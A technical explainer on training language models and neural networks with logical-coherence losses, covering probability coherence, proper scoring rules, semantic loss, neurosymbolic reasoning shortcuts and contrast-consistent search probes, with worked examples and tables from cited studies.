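# Balancing logical coherence against informativeness in training objectives

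## Coherent probabilities, and why an uninformative answer passes

Developers usually train a language model against labels, meaning correct answers or human verdicts on its outputs, but for some questions nobody can supply labels. One substitute is to compare the model's answers with one another and penalize contradictions, which a program can detect without knowing the true answers. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) give a simple example in which a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a claim having support and, when asked the negated question, assigns 0.6 to the same claim lacking support. At least one of those numbers must be wrong, whether or not the claim has support.

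Penalizing a model for contradicting itself leaves a known loophole. The model can avoid the penalty by answering "maximally uncertain" to every question, which tells users nothing. Researchers close the loophole by adding a second training term that rewards confident answers. But a false answer can be as confident as a true one, so the results depend heavily on how the two terms are balanced.

A *credence* is the probability that a model assigns to a statement being true. A *world* is a logically possible assignment of true or false to every statement under consideration. "It will be warm" and "it will rain" have four worlds, since either can be true with or without the other, while a statement and its negation have only two. Credences are *coherent* when some probability distribution over worlds could produce them, meaning that a total weight of 1 can be divided among the worlds so that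 each statement's credence equals the combined weight of the worlds in which it is true. Credences of 0.7 in a statement and 0.6 in its negation are incoherent because the two worlds would need weights of 0.7 and 0.6, which add up to 1.3. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) presents coherence as logical consistency extended to probabilities, with a weighted mixture of worlds replacing the single world that a consistent set of beliefs matches.

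### Checking answers when nobody has the labels

Labels can be unavailable because the event lies in the future, because human raters can't tell a correct output from a plausible one, or because the model is better than any available judge. The second problem motivated *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022). *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) illustrates what can still be checked in such cases. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. It must then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because a team can't win the cup without doing so. If it gives a lower number, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the check can't identify which. Any training signal built on such checks has the same limit.

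Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) rely heavily on this idea in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They propose a system that would assign probabilities to natural-language statements, including statements about what people intend or believe, which no dataset can confirm directly. Training would fit the system to a fixed body of evidence and remove inconsistencies among its predictions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which a model labels its own training data, subject to a cruder consistency check. When the model compares outputs A and B, "A is better" and "B is better" cannot both be true.

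Today's models still give incoherent probabilities that such training could correct. Li and colleagues asked models 480 pairs of questions of the form "is the label X?" and "is the label not X?", for which the two probabilities of "yes" should sum to 1. The sums from Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, were off by 0.064 on average. Those from the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B were off by 0.293 when the probability was read from its first output token, and by 0.122 when the model wrote the probability out. Under the first-token method, Qwen3.8-27B rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs.

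*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) uses a harder test. A model estimates the probability of an event directly, then estimates the parts of the same calculation in separate calls, such as how likely a news source is to be careful and how likely the event is if the source is careful or careless. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct estimate was within about 2 percentage points of the probability calculated from the parts. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro showed larger discrepancies that persisted after rewording. In all seven models tested, larger discrepancies were associated with larger errors relative to the known true probability (rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). Potash notes that part of this link is arithmetic, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. However, two answers can agree and both be far off.

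### The rules, and the solid they enclose

The simplest rule concerns negation. Every world makes exactly one of A and "not A" true, so their weights must total 1:

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

For a conjunction, coherence fixes a range instead of a single value:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

The upper bound holds because A and B are each true in every world where both are true. The lower bound holds because all the worlds together have a total weight of 1. If the weights of the worlds where A is true and the worlds where B is true add up to more than 1, the two groups must overlap by at least the excess. With a credence of 0.7 in warm weather and 0.6 in rain, the credence in "warm and rainy" can be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. Recent models rarely break the upper bound in its simplest form. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports English-language violation rates of 0% for Gemini Flash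 3, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, 5% for Haiku 4.5 and 10% for Mistral Large.

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, use the warm-and-rainy example to draw the whole set of coherent credences. Write the three credences (warm, rainy, warm and rainy) as coordinates of a point in a cube with sides of length 1. The four worlds are then four of the cube's eight corners:

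- warm and rainy: (1, 1, 1)
- warm and dry: (1, 0, 0)
- cold and rainy: (0, 1, 0)
- cold and dry: (0, 0, 0)

The cube's other corners are impossible. The corner (1, 1, 0), for instance, would mean that it is warm and that it is rainy, but that it is not both. The statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that credences are coherent exactly when they are a weighted average of the four possible corners. These averages fill a tetrahedron, a solid with four corners and four flat faces. Weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on the worlds in the order above give the point (0.7, 0.6, 0.4). Each face corresponds to one inequality. The credence in the conjunction must be at least 0, at most P(A), at most P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1. The tetrahedron takes up one sixth of the cube, so the check rules out most combinations of three numbers.

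Coherence does not rule out any answer inside the solid. For example, on a cold, dry day, the answer (1, 1, 1) is coherent even though all three probabilities are wrong.

### The uniform answer, and the cruder habit of saying one half

If the four worlds have equal weight, the credences are 1/2 for warm, 1/2 for rainy and 1/4 for both, which is the centre of the tetrahedron. The same construction works for any set of statements. If there are N worlds, each statement's credence is the share of the N worlds in which it is true. These credences are coherent by definition because they come from a probability distribution over worlds, and this holds however many checks there are and however complicated they are. A model that always answered this way would pass every valid check without indicating which world is the actual one.

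This policy differs from answering 1/2 to every question, although the two coincide for a statement and its negation. Burns and colleagues give that 0.5/0.5 answer as the reason their consistency loss cannot be used alone. Answering 1/2 for each of A, B and "A and B" also passes, since the probability of "A and B" can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2 when A and B each have probability 1/2. But this is a strange answer for a model with no opinion. If A is "warm" and B is "rainy", the only distribution that produces it puts weight 1/2 on "warm and rainy" and 1/2 on "cold and dry", which implies that warmth and rain always come together.

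Answering 1/2 to every question is incoherent for other sets of questions, such as A, "A and B" and "A and not B". The last two are the two ways A can be true, so their credences must add up to the credence in A, but 1/2 + 1/2 is 1. The uniform distribution over the four truth assignments to A and B gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which meets this requirement.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) assembled ten checks for models that predict future events. They point out that a forecaster who says 50% to everything passes three of them: negation, paraphrase, and a rule that a forecast must equal the average of the forecasts one would make after learning some further fact. By their formulas, the forecaster also passes the four checks on implications, conjunctions and disjunctions that involve only inequalities or matching sums, but fails the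 remaining three. One of these requires P(A) times the probability of B given A to equal P(A and B), but the forecaster's answers make the product 1/4 and P(A and B) 1/2. Forecasts derived from a uniform distribution over worlds pass all ten checks.

Adding questions, and with them more coherence checks, can change the uniform answer, but an uninformative answer still passes. If "it will rain" is the only statement, there are two possible worlds, and the uniform credence in rain is 1/2. Adding "it will rain heavily", which implies rain, makes three worlds: no rain, light rain and heavy rain. The uniform credence in rain rises to 2/3 without any new evidence about the weather. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) makes the general point that a uniform distribution over the finest description of the possibilities can be uneven over a coarser one.

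Paleka and colleagues expect that a forecaster without a consistent model of the world would struggle to pass many varied checks at once. That seems right as far as logic goes, because a model has to work out which statements imply or exclude which others to give the uniform answer, and a model that takes shortcuts may well fail. But users care about which world is actual, and a model can give the uniform answer without any evidence about that.

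Sometimes the definition of consistency itself lets an uninformative answer pass. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) study models that judge whether a conversation breaks any of 57 rules. They code "yes" as 1, "unsure" as 1/2 and "no" as 0, and count a judge as consistent when its verdict on the whole ruleset equals the highest of its verdicts on the individual rules. A judge that answers "unsure" for every rule and for the ruleset therefore counts as consistent. In their training experiment, they avoid this by tying the verdict on the ruleset to the original model's verdicts on the individual rules.

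### Entropy: how much an answer leaves open

Saying that one answer is less informative than another requires a measure, and the usual one is *entropy*. It is zero when a distribution puts all its weight on one world and highest when it spreads the weight evenly. For weights p₁, p₂, … on the worlds,

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where a world of weight zero contributes nothing. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. Many papers use natural logarithms, which multiply every value by about 0.69 and change nothing else. *Informativeness* is then the distance below the maximum, which for four worlds is 2 bits.

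| Weights on (both, warm only, rainy only, neither) | Credences in warm, rainy, both | Entropy | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 | 1.36 bits | 0.64 bits |
| 1/2, 0, 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The third row is the all-halves answer. By this measure it is more informative than the second row, even though it looks more cautious, because it rules out two of the four worlds.

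The questions don't always determine a single distribution. For example, credences of 1/2 in warm and 1/2 in rainy, with no question about the conjunction, fit the first and third rows equally well. Hess and Levine suggest choosing the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit, which here is the first row. This follows the principle of maximum entropy, which *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* explains as adopting the distribution that adds the least information beyond the stated constraints. With no constraints, the principle gives the uniform distribution.

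All four corners of the tetrahedron have zero entropy, so low entropy is not evidence of truth, and minimizing entropy does not favor the correct corner over the others. High entropy is not always a fault, since a credence of 1/2 that a fair coin will land heads is coherent and correct, though uninformative.

### What a model gains by becoming coherent

Incoherence does worsen a forecaster's score, and a theorem quantifies by how much. The theorem concerns *proper scoring rules*, which are penalties that a forecaster minimizes, in expectation, only by reporting the probability it actually holds. The standard example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the credence and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Somebody whose real credence is 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65. If the penalty were the absolute difference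 instead, reporting 0.65 would lower the expected penalty.

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, add up the penalties over all the statements in a set and prove two things for any continuous proper score:

1. For every incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set with a lower total penalty in every world.
2. For a coherent set of credences, no other set does at least as well in every world.

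The replacement in the first part is the coherent point nearest the original credences, and for the Brier score a simple geometric argument is nearly a proof of the result. The total penalty is the squared distance from the credences to the corner that represents the actual world. The coherent credences form a solid without dents, so moving from a point outside it to the nearest point on it reduces the distance to every point of the solid, including every corner. The penalty therefore falls whichever corner represents the actual world. The argument for other proper scores is similar but uses a different notion of distance. In Hess and Levine's restatement, the total penalty falls in every world by at least the distance between the original credences and their replacement. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, weakens the continuity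 condition and shows that the weaker version is the best possible.

An example from Predd and colleagues can be applied to the rain statements. A forecaster gives 0.95 to heavy rain and 0.55 to rain, although rain must be at least as likely as heavy rain. The nearest coherent credences are 0.75 for both, at a squared distance of 0.08. The table gives the total Brier penalties, including those for the uniform answer.

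| World | Incoherent (0.95, 0.55) | Nearest coherent (0.75, 0.75) | Uniform (1/3, 2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.556 |
| Light rain | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.222 |
| No rain | 1.205 | 1.125 | 0.556 |

The correction reduces the total penalty by 0.08 in two of the worlds and by 0.48 in the third. The guarantee covers only the total, not the penalty on each statement. In the earlier example, the correction turns credences of 0.7 and 0.6 in a claim and its negation into 0.55 and 0.45. If the claim is true, the penalty on the claim rises from 0.09 to about 0.20, while the penalty on the negation falls from 0.36 to about 0.20. This may partly explain a disappointing result in Paleka and colleagues, who built a forecaster that generates related questions, makes its answers to them coherent and reports only the corrected answer to the original question. The forecaster became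 more consistent on the checks they had optimized for, but its accuracy did not reliably improve.

The theorem guarantees no improvement for a model that already gives the uniform answer, because its credences are already coherent. By the second part of the theorem, any change to those credences raises the penalty in at least one world. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how likely that world is, which coherence checks don't measure. The forecaster in the table is incoherent but still scores better than the uniform answer whenever it rains heavily.

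## How a coherence check becomes a loss, and where the loss is lowest

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters in whichever direction lowers a penalty, called the loss. A pass-or-fail check doesn't show which direction that is, so developers need a loss that falls smoothly as the conflict between answers shrinks. The usual losses treat flat contradictions alike but differ on hedging. An answer of 1/2 receives no penalty under some of them and a large one under others, although it is equally coherent in both cases.

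### Distance to the coherent set

Hess and Levine measure the incoherence of a set of credences by its distance to the nearest coherent set. Write p for the credence in A and q for the credence in "not A". The coherent pairs lie on the line p + q = 1, and the squared distance from any pair to that line is (p + q − 1)²/2. Doubling it to remove the fraction gives

(p + q − 1)²

which is also the coherence term that Burns and colleagues used. Credences of 0.7 and 0.6 cost 0.3², or 0.09. Gradient descent lowers both at the same rate, since nothing in the formula depends on which of them is further from the truth.

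The loss is zero wherever the two probabilities sum to 1, so (1/2, 1/2), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) tie for the lowest value. For larger sets of statements, the uniform answer is also tied for the lowest loss, so a model that gives it gets zero gradient.

Distance need not mean squared distance. Another option is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the extra penalty that somebody should expect, under a logarithmic scoring rule, for reporting one probability when a different one is right. If the right probability is r and the reported one is p, the divergence is

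r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))

It is zero when the two are equal. Swapping r and p changes the value, so there are two versions of the distance. Hess and Levine show that for a statement and its negation both versions come to nearly the same thing when the conflict is small:

(p + q − 1)² / [(1 − p + q)(1 + p − q)]

The denominator is 1 when p and q are equal and shrinks towards 0 as they approach opposite extremes. Credences of 0.51 and 0.51 therefore give a loss of 0.0004 under both the squared and KL versions. Credences of 0.96 and 0.06 also add up to 1.02 and give the same squared loss, but their KL loss is about 0.0021. The higher KL loss seems reasonable, because a first credence of 0.96 implies 0.04 for the second, and 0.06 is 50% higher than that.

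The two versions differ more when the conflict is large. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a statement and 0.99 to a paraphrase of it. Coherence requires a single credence for both. With the formula as written above, the nearest such credence is 0.91, because this version averages the logarithms of the odds. With r and p swapped, it is the plain average, 0.745. Choosing the first version therefore gives extreme answers extra influence. But neither version penalizes hedging, and the uniform answer still has a loss of exactly zero.

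### Noise makes extreme answers cheaper

Hess and Levine suggest that a KL loss might nevertheless encourage confident answers without a separate confidence term, because real outputs are noisy. Their argument concerns the *logit*, ln(p/(1 − p)), the number a classifier computes before converting it to a probability. Suppose that without noise the classifier would output p for A and 1 − p for "not A", and that independent noise with variance S² disturbs each logit.

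1. A small change in the logit changes the credence by p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.25 at a credence of 1/2 and about 0.01 at 0.99, so the same noise moves an extreme credence far less.
2. Each credence then has a variance of about S²p²(1 − p)². The sum p + q − 1 contains two independent errors, which makes its variance about 2S²p²(1 − p)².
3. The errors average out to roughly zero, so this variance is also the expected squared loss.
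4. For nearly coherent credences, the denominator of the KL loss is about 4p(1 − p). Dividing by it gives an expected KL loss of about S²p(1 − p)/2.

With S = 0.5, the two formulas give these values:

| Intended credence in A | Expected squared loss | Expected KL loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0313 | 0.0313 |
| 0.9 | 0.0041 | 0.0113 |
| 0.99 | 0.00005 | 0.0012 |

Both losses are highest at 1/2 and zero at 0 and 1. Hess and Levine carry out the calculation only for the KL loss, but the effect also occurs with the squared loss. The squared loss falls faster on the way from 1/2 to either extreme, but the total reduction is S²/8 for both.

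This is a weak remedy for the loophole. The formulas give the same value for p and 1 − p, so with noise, certainty in a false answer has the same loss as certainty in a true one. They also hold S fixed, but a classifier can reduce S instead. A classifier that ignores its input and always outputs a logit of 0 has no noise, so it answers 1/2 to everything with zero loss.

### Semantic loss: a price on hedging

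Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, start from a different idea. Toss a separate biased coin for each statement, with the model's credence as the chance that it lands on "true". The *semantic loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the result satisfies the logical constraint. For the constraint "exactly one of A and not-A is true", it is

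−ln[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

The loss is zero when the credences in A and "not A" are certain, whether they are (1, 0) or (0, 1). Credences of 1/2 in each are also coherent, but their loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, because the loss is calculated as if A and "not A" were independent, which gives a 50% chance that both or neither will be true. With ten mutually exclusive options and a credence of 1/10 in each, the loss rises to about 0.95.

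Semantic loss combines a coherence check with a confidence term. It is therefore not strictly a coherence loss, since it is above zero for most coherent credences, and the confidence term can outweigh the coherence check. Coherent credences of 0.7 and 0.3 have a loss of 0.54, while credences of 0.9 and 0.3, which are incoherent because they add up to 1.2, have a loss of only 0.42. At exactly (1/2, 1/2) the slope of the loss is zero, but this point is unstable because a slight shift towards either answer lowers the loss, and training then enlarges the shift.

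Xu and colleagues see this pressure as an advantage. They added the semantic loss to ordinary training on labelled images so that the network would also make confident predictions on images without labels. With 100 labelled handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%. Accuracy still reached 96.3% when they replaced the semantic loss with a plain entropy penalty, which suggests that most of the gain came from the pressure to make confident predictions.

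Their experiments on harder constraints show how that pressure can change a network's errors. In one, a network had to mark the shortest path between two points on a small grid, and the constraint required its output to be a connected path between them. Adding semantic loss raised the share of valid paths from 7.0% to 69.9% and the share of fully correct answers from 5.6% to 28.5%. Valid but wrong paths (the first share minus the second) also rose, from 1.4% of all outputs to 41.4%. Similarly, when a network predicted how people would rank four kinds of sushi, valid but wrong rankings rose from 1.7% to 41.7%. After training with the constraint, many mistakes could therefore no longer be detected by checking whether the output was valid.

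### Does the independence assumption cause the overconfidence?

Using separate coins means assuming independence, and *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) attributes the pressure towards certainty to that assumption. Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with logical rules. The paper's example is a traffic light whose red and green lamps cannot both be on, which leaves three possible worlds: red only, green only, or neither. With independent credences r and g, the constraint holds with probability 1 − rg, so the loss reaches zero only if r = 0 or g = 0. The model therefore has to become certain that one particular lamp is off, although the rule gives no evidence about which. Giving each lamp a credence of 1/3, as the uniform distribution over the three worlds does, produces a loss of about 0.12.

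Their general theorem uses *implicants*, which are choices of true or false for some of the statements that guarantee the constraint holds, whatever the values of the others. "Red is off" is an implicant of the traffic-light rule. The theorem states that independent credences have zero semantic loss exactly when the truth values the model is certain of form an implicant. If a statement's credence is strictly between 0 and 1, the model gives some probability to both true and false. Because the credences are independent, every combination of truth values for the uncertain statements then has some probability, and the loss is zero only if all of those combinations satisfy the constraint.

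For the rule "exactly one of A and not-A is true", fixing the truth value of one statement doesn't guarantee that the rule holds, so every implicant must fix both. The loss is therefore zero only at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and higher between them. A model that has settled on the wrong answer has to pass through higher losses to reach the right one.

The theorem does not apply to a model that outputs one probability for each world instead of one for each lamp. Such a model can give 1/3 to each permitted world, for a loss of zero. Yet when van Krieken and colleagues trained one by gradient descent, starting from a probability of 0.7 that both lamps were on, it tended to put nearly all the probability on a single world.

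Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, replied that the problem came from a "truncated" loss that leaves out negative examples, which are inputs that break the rule and are labeled as doing so. They represented each lamp by an image of a handwritten digit, 1 for on and 0 for off, and labeled each pair of images only by whether it obeyed the rule. With negative examples included, two independent networks learned to classify both lamps correctly. Without them, the networks classified both lamps as off for every input, even when both were on.

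Faronius and Dos Martires also trained a single network with one output per world, and it did badly even with negative examples. It gave most of the probability to the same output for all three permitted combinations. They explain this with a theorem about how such outputs change during training. When several worlds are acceptable, training pushes each one up in proportion to its current probability, so the world that starts with the highest probability increases its lead. They conclude that independence helps learning.

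Their experiment does show that independent networks can learn the right answers from labels on whole combinations. The complaint about a non-standard definition is less convincing, since Xu and colleagues' own formula sums over only the worlds that satisfy the constraint and has no term for violations. Xu and colleagues always used the loss together with labelled data, but a model trained only on its own consistency has no such data. Nobody can collect negative examples for it either, because a statement and its negation are never both true, so the loss without negative examples is the one that applies.

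In the next round of the dispute, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) showed that negative examples can also be insufficient. The paper pointed out that the traffic-light test was unusually easy, because a pair that breaks the rule must show two 1s, so its label identifies both digits. It instead used a task whose label records only whether two images, each a 0 or a 1, show different digits. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets all of these labels right. For pairs that differ, the loss has the same formula as for A and "not A".

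All 20 of their independent networks learned to predict the labels, but 11 of them swapped the digits with high confidence. An independent network cannot hedge here, because giving each digit a probability of 1/2 would put 1/4 on each of the four combinations, and half of the total probability would fall on the wrong label.

Van Krieken and colleagues also tested two kinds of network that can divide probability among the worlds that fit the label. One kind has an output for each combination of digits. The other is autoregressive, meaning it predicts one digit and then the second given the first. They tested each kind under semantic loss and under a loss that favours an even split over the worlds that fit the label. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

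| Network and loss | Digits right, traffic lights | Digits right, same-or-different task | Calibration error, same-or-different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, semantic loss | 99.9% | 45.0% | 55.0 points |
| One output per combination, semantic loss | 69.3% | 53.6% | 45.0 points |
| Autoregressive, semantic loss | 99.9% | 45.0% | 55.0 points |
| One output per combination, even split | 75.7% | 45.6% | 6.6 points |
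| Autoregressive, even split | 88.8% | 51.0% | 10.2 points |

The autoregressive network was able to hedge, but when trained with semantic loss it was as overconfident as the networks that assume independence. Dropping that assumption therefore makes hedging possible but does not ensure that training produces it. Changing the loss did produce hedging where the labels could not determine the correct answer, but it also lowered the autoregressive network's accuracy on the traffic lights, where the labels could determine it.

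### Implications, and the option of denying the premise

Many useful checks have the form "if A then B", such as "if it rains heavily, it rains". If a and b are the model's credences in A and B, coherence requires only that a is at most b, so the distance-based loss is (a − b)²/2 when a is larger and zero otherwise. Semantic loss is −ln(1 − a(1 − b)), which reaches zero only if the model is certain that A is false or certain that B is true. The traffic-light rule also has this form, since it amounts to "if red is on, green is off".

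In fuzzy logic, which replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, a common formula for the truth of an implication is 1 − a + ab, the same quantity that appears inside the logarithm above. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) uses the rule that all ravens are black to explain the difficulty. If a model labels a bird as a raven and as not black, it can resolve the conflict by relabeling the bird as black or as not a raven. Both corrections raise the truth of the rule by the same amount.

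Training often pushes much harder toward one of the two repairs than the other. The slope of 1 − a + ab is −(1 − b) with respect to a, and a with respect to b. On an input unrelated to the rule, where both credences are 0.1, the push to deny A is nine times as strong as the push to affirm B. Most inputs are unrelated to any given rule, so these pushes add up.

*Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He, Dai and Li, 2022) calls this *implication bias* and shows that losses built from common fuzzy operators have it. In the paper's demonstration, all blue points are circles and all circles are blue, and the network has labels for shape but not for colour. Training with either "blue implies circle" or "circle implies blue" made the network stop predicting blue, although it had identified the colours correctly at the start. With one of the rules, it also got shapes wrong,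 despite having labels for them. To correct the bias, the paper reduces the influence of inputs whose loss is already low, either by ignoring those below a threshold or by squaring each input's loss.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, tested the problem on handwritten digits. They replaced the labels on all the 6s with a rule: if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule by not reading upside-down images as 9s, and all five earlier methods they tried pushed the network toward doing this. A network trained without the rule failed to read an upside-down 6 as a 9 in 27.4% of cases. With the rule, the share rose to between 44.2% and 97.0%, depending on the method, and none of the five networks recognised any 6s. Semantic loss lowered overall accuracy to 85.5%, from 89.4% without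 the rule.

Their own method rewrites the rule as "not a 9 upside down, or a 6" and gives each option a cost that is zero when the option holds. The loss is a weighted average of the two costs,

τ × cost(not a 9 upside down) + (1 − τ) × cost(a 6)

where τ, which they call a *dual variable*, lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts τ along with the network, so the balance between the two options can settle gradually. The network trained this way recognised 97.7% of the 6s and got 98.8% of all digits right.

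However, the method does not move the lowest point of the loss. Li, Liu and colleagues prove that once the dual variables settle, the loss for an "or" is the smaller of the losses for its two parts. That is still zero for a network that always denies the 9. The method changes the route that training takes, and this route may depend on details of the set-up. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) ran the same task with 10,000 training examples and five passes through the data, and the network trained with Li, Liu and colleagues' method recognised none of the 6s. Under semantic loss, the network never read an upside-down 6 as a 9, but it also recognised no 6s.

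Two methods did learn the missing digit in Takemura and Inoue's tests. DeepStochLog, an existing system that expresses rules as a probabilistic grammar, recognised 97.7% of the 6s. Their own method, which encodes the rules as a matrix and links each network output to one logical statement, recognised 92.3%. It still partly relied on the shortcut, failing to read an upside-down 6 as a 9 in 77.7% of cases, compared with 33.0% for a network trained without the rule. When they hid the 9s instead, their method recognised only 65.6% of them, while DeepStochLog recognised 96.2%. They credit the direct link between outputs and statements, but acknowledge that NeurASP, another system with such a link, recognised no 6s. It is still unclear why some of these systems escape the shortcut.

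The table compares the losses on the constraints discussed above. The uniform answer gives every permitted world equal weight. The third column gives the answers with the lowest loss that a model could repeat for every input, and that loss is zero in each case.

| Loss | Cost of the uniform answer | Cheapest answer that needs no evidence | Built-in pressure towards certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, A and not-A | 0 | The uniform answer, or any other coherent one | None without noise; with noise, the expected loss is about 2S²p²(1 − p)² |
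| KL distance, A and not-A | 0 | The uniform answer, or any other coherent one | None without noise; with noise, the expected loss is about S²p(1 − p)/2 |
| Semantic loss, A and not-A | 0.69 | Certainty in A every time, or in not-A every time | Strong: the loss is zero only when both credences are certain |
| Semantic loss, "if A then B" | 0.12 | Denying A every time, or affirming B every time | Strong for one of the two statements; the other can take any value |
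| Semantic loss, one probability per world | 0 | The uniform answer, or any other spread over permitted worlds | None at the lowest point, but gradient descent enlarges whichever permitted world leads |

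## Terms that reward confidence

Distance-based losses do not penalize the uniform answer, so developers who train with them add a confidence term. The most closely studied case is contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find out what a language model represents as true, even when its outputs are false. The method leaves the language model unchanged and trains only a small classifier on its internal activations, which makes it fairly easy to see what each term contributes.

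### Contrast-consistent search

The method works as follows:

1. Take a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". These two texts form a *contrast pair*. One is true and the other false, but no label records which.
2. Run the language model on both texts and save its activations, the list of numbers that one of its layers computes for the last token.
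3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. Otherwise the easiest difference to pick up would be the final word itself.
4. Train a *linear probe*, which multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total to a probability.

If p is the probability that the probe gives the "Yes" text and q the probability that it gives the "No" text, the loss for each pair is

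(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The squared sum is the coherence loss. The squared minimum is the confidence term, with a confidence weight λ of 1.

A probe trained on the coherence loss alone can reach zero loss by outputting 1/2 for every text, and one trained on the confidence term alone can do so by outputting 0 for every text, which amounts to denying both "Yes" and "No". Burns and colleagues interpret the confidence term as a further consistency rule, that every statement is either true or false. The term's formula is weaker than that rule, since it reaches zero when one of the two probabilities is zero, whatever the other is. The sum of the two terms is zero only when the probabilities are (1, 0) or (0, 1).

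The two terms also conflict during training. At the coherent answer (0.4, 0.6), the confidence term acts only on the 0.4 and lowers it. The pair then adds up to less than 1, so the coherence loss pushes both numbers up. A probe that ignores its input and gives every text the same number does best at 0.4, where the loss is 0.20, compared with 0.25 at 1/2. The confidence term therefore makes the best uninformed answer slightly incoherent.

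Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times from random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they averaged p and 1 − q and compared the result with 1/2. Swapping p and q leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss cannot determine whether a high number means "true" or "false". They scored both readings and reported the better one. They note that conjunctions could in principle identify the right reading without labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, the claim that both are true must be false, so the group containing that claim is the false one.

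They tested six models on ten datasets, with tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews and choosing the more plausible ending for a story. Averaged over five of the models, the probes answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The averages leave out the sixth, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. When asked directly, the models answered 67.2% correctly, after a calibration step that made each model choose the two answers equally often. Probes with access to labels reached 83.7%. The difference between the probes without labels and direct questions varied widely by model. For T5, accuracy rose from 58.8% with direct questions to 71.5% with probes, but for RoBERTa it fell from 64.3% to 62.1%.

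A much simpler method, with no coherence loss or confidence term, came close, averaging 70.1%. It takes the difference between the two activations in each pair, finds the direction along which these differences vary most, and sorts the questions by which side of zero their differences fall on along that direction.

### More than a guard against one half

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed one term at a time from the training loss of probes on Llama-2-7b. Their confidence term, min(p, q, 1 − p, 1 − q)², treats 0 and 1 alike. On Amazon reviews, accuracy was 93% with both terms, 94% with the confidence term alone and 67% with the coherence term alone. On IMDB film reviews, the figures were 87%, 81% and 60%.

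The confidence term seems to do more than block the all-halves answer. Schouten and Bloem dropped the term and tried blocking that answer by fixing the length of the probe's weight vector and removing every direction along which the training activations did not vary. Accuracy was only 64% on Amazon and 58% on IMDB.

Their explanation is that, with the length of the weight vector fixed, a probe can give probabilities far from 1/2 only by pointing in a direction along which the activations vary a lot. The coherence loss instead favours directions with little variation, because both probabilities then stay near 1/2 and add up to about 1, whatever the direction represents. The confidence term steers the probe towards directions with more variation. In contrast pairs, the direction that separates true from false text is often among those with the most variation, partly because researchers write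 the pairs to differ in little else.

Schouten and Bloem therefore replace both terms with a ratio. They look for the direction along which the sum of a pair's two activations varies least, relative to how much the activations vary individually. Linear algebra can find this direction directly, so the method needs no random starting point or confidence weight. Its accuracy was nearly identical to that of contrast-consistent search on the datasets where the latter was reliable. But on COPA, a test of cause and effect, a closely related version that uses a difference instead of a ratio mainly picked out whether an answer described something pleasant. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that any yes-no property of the questions can reach zero loss on both of the original terms.

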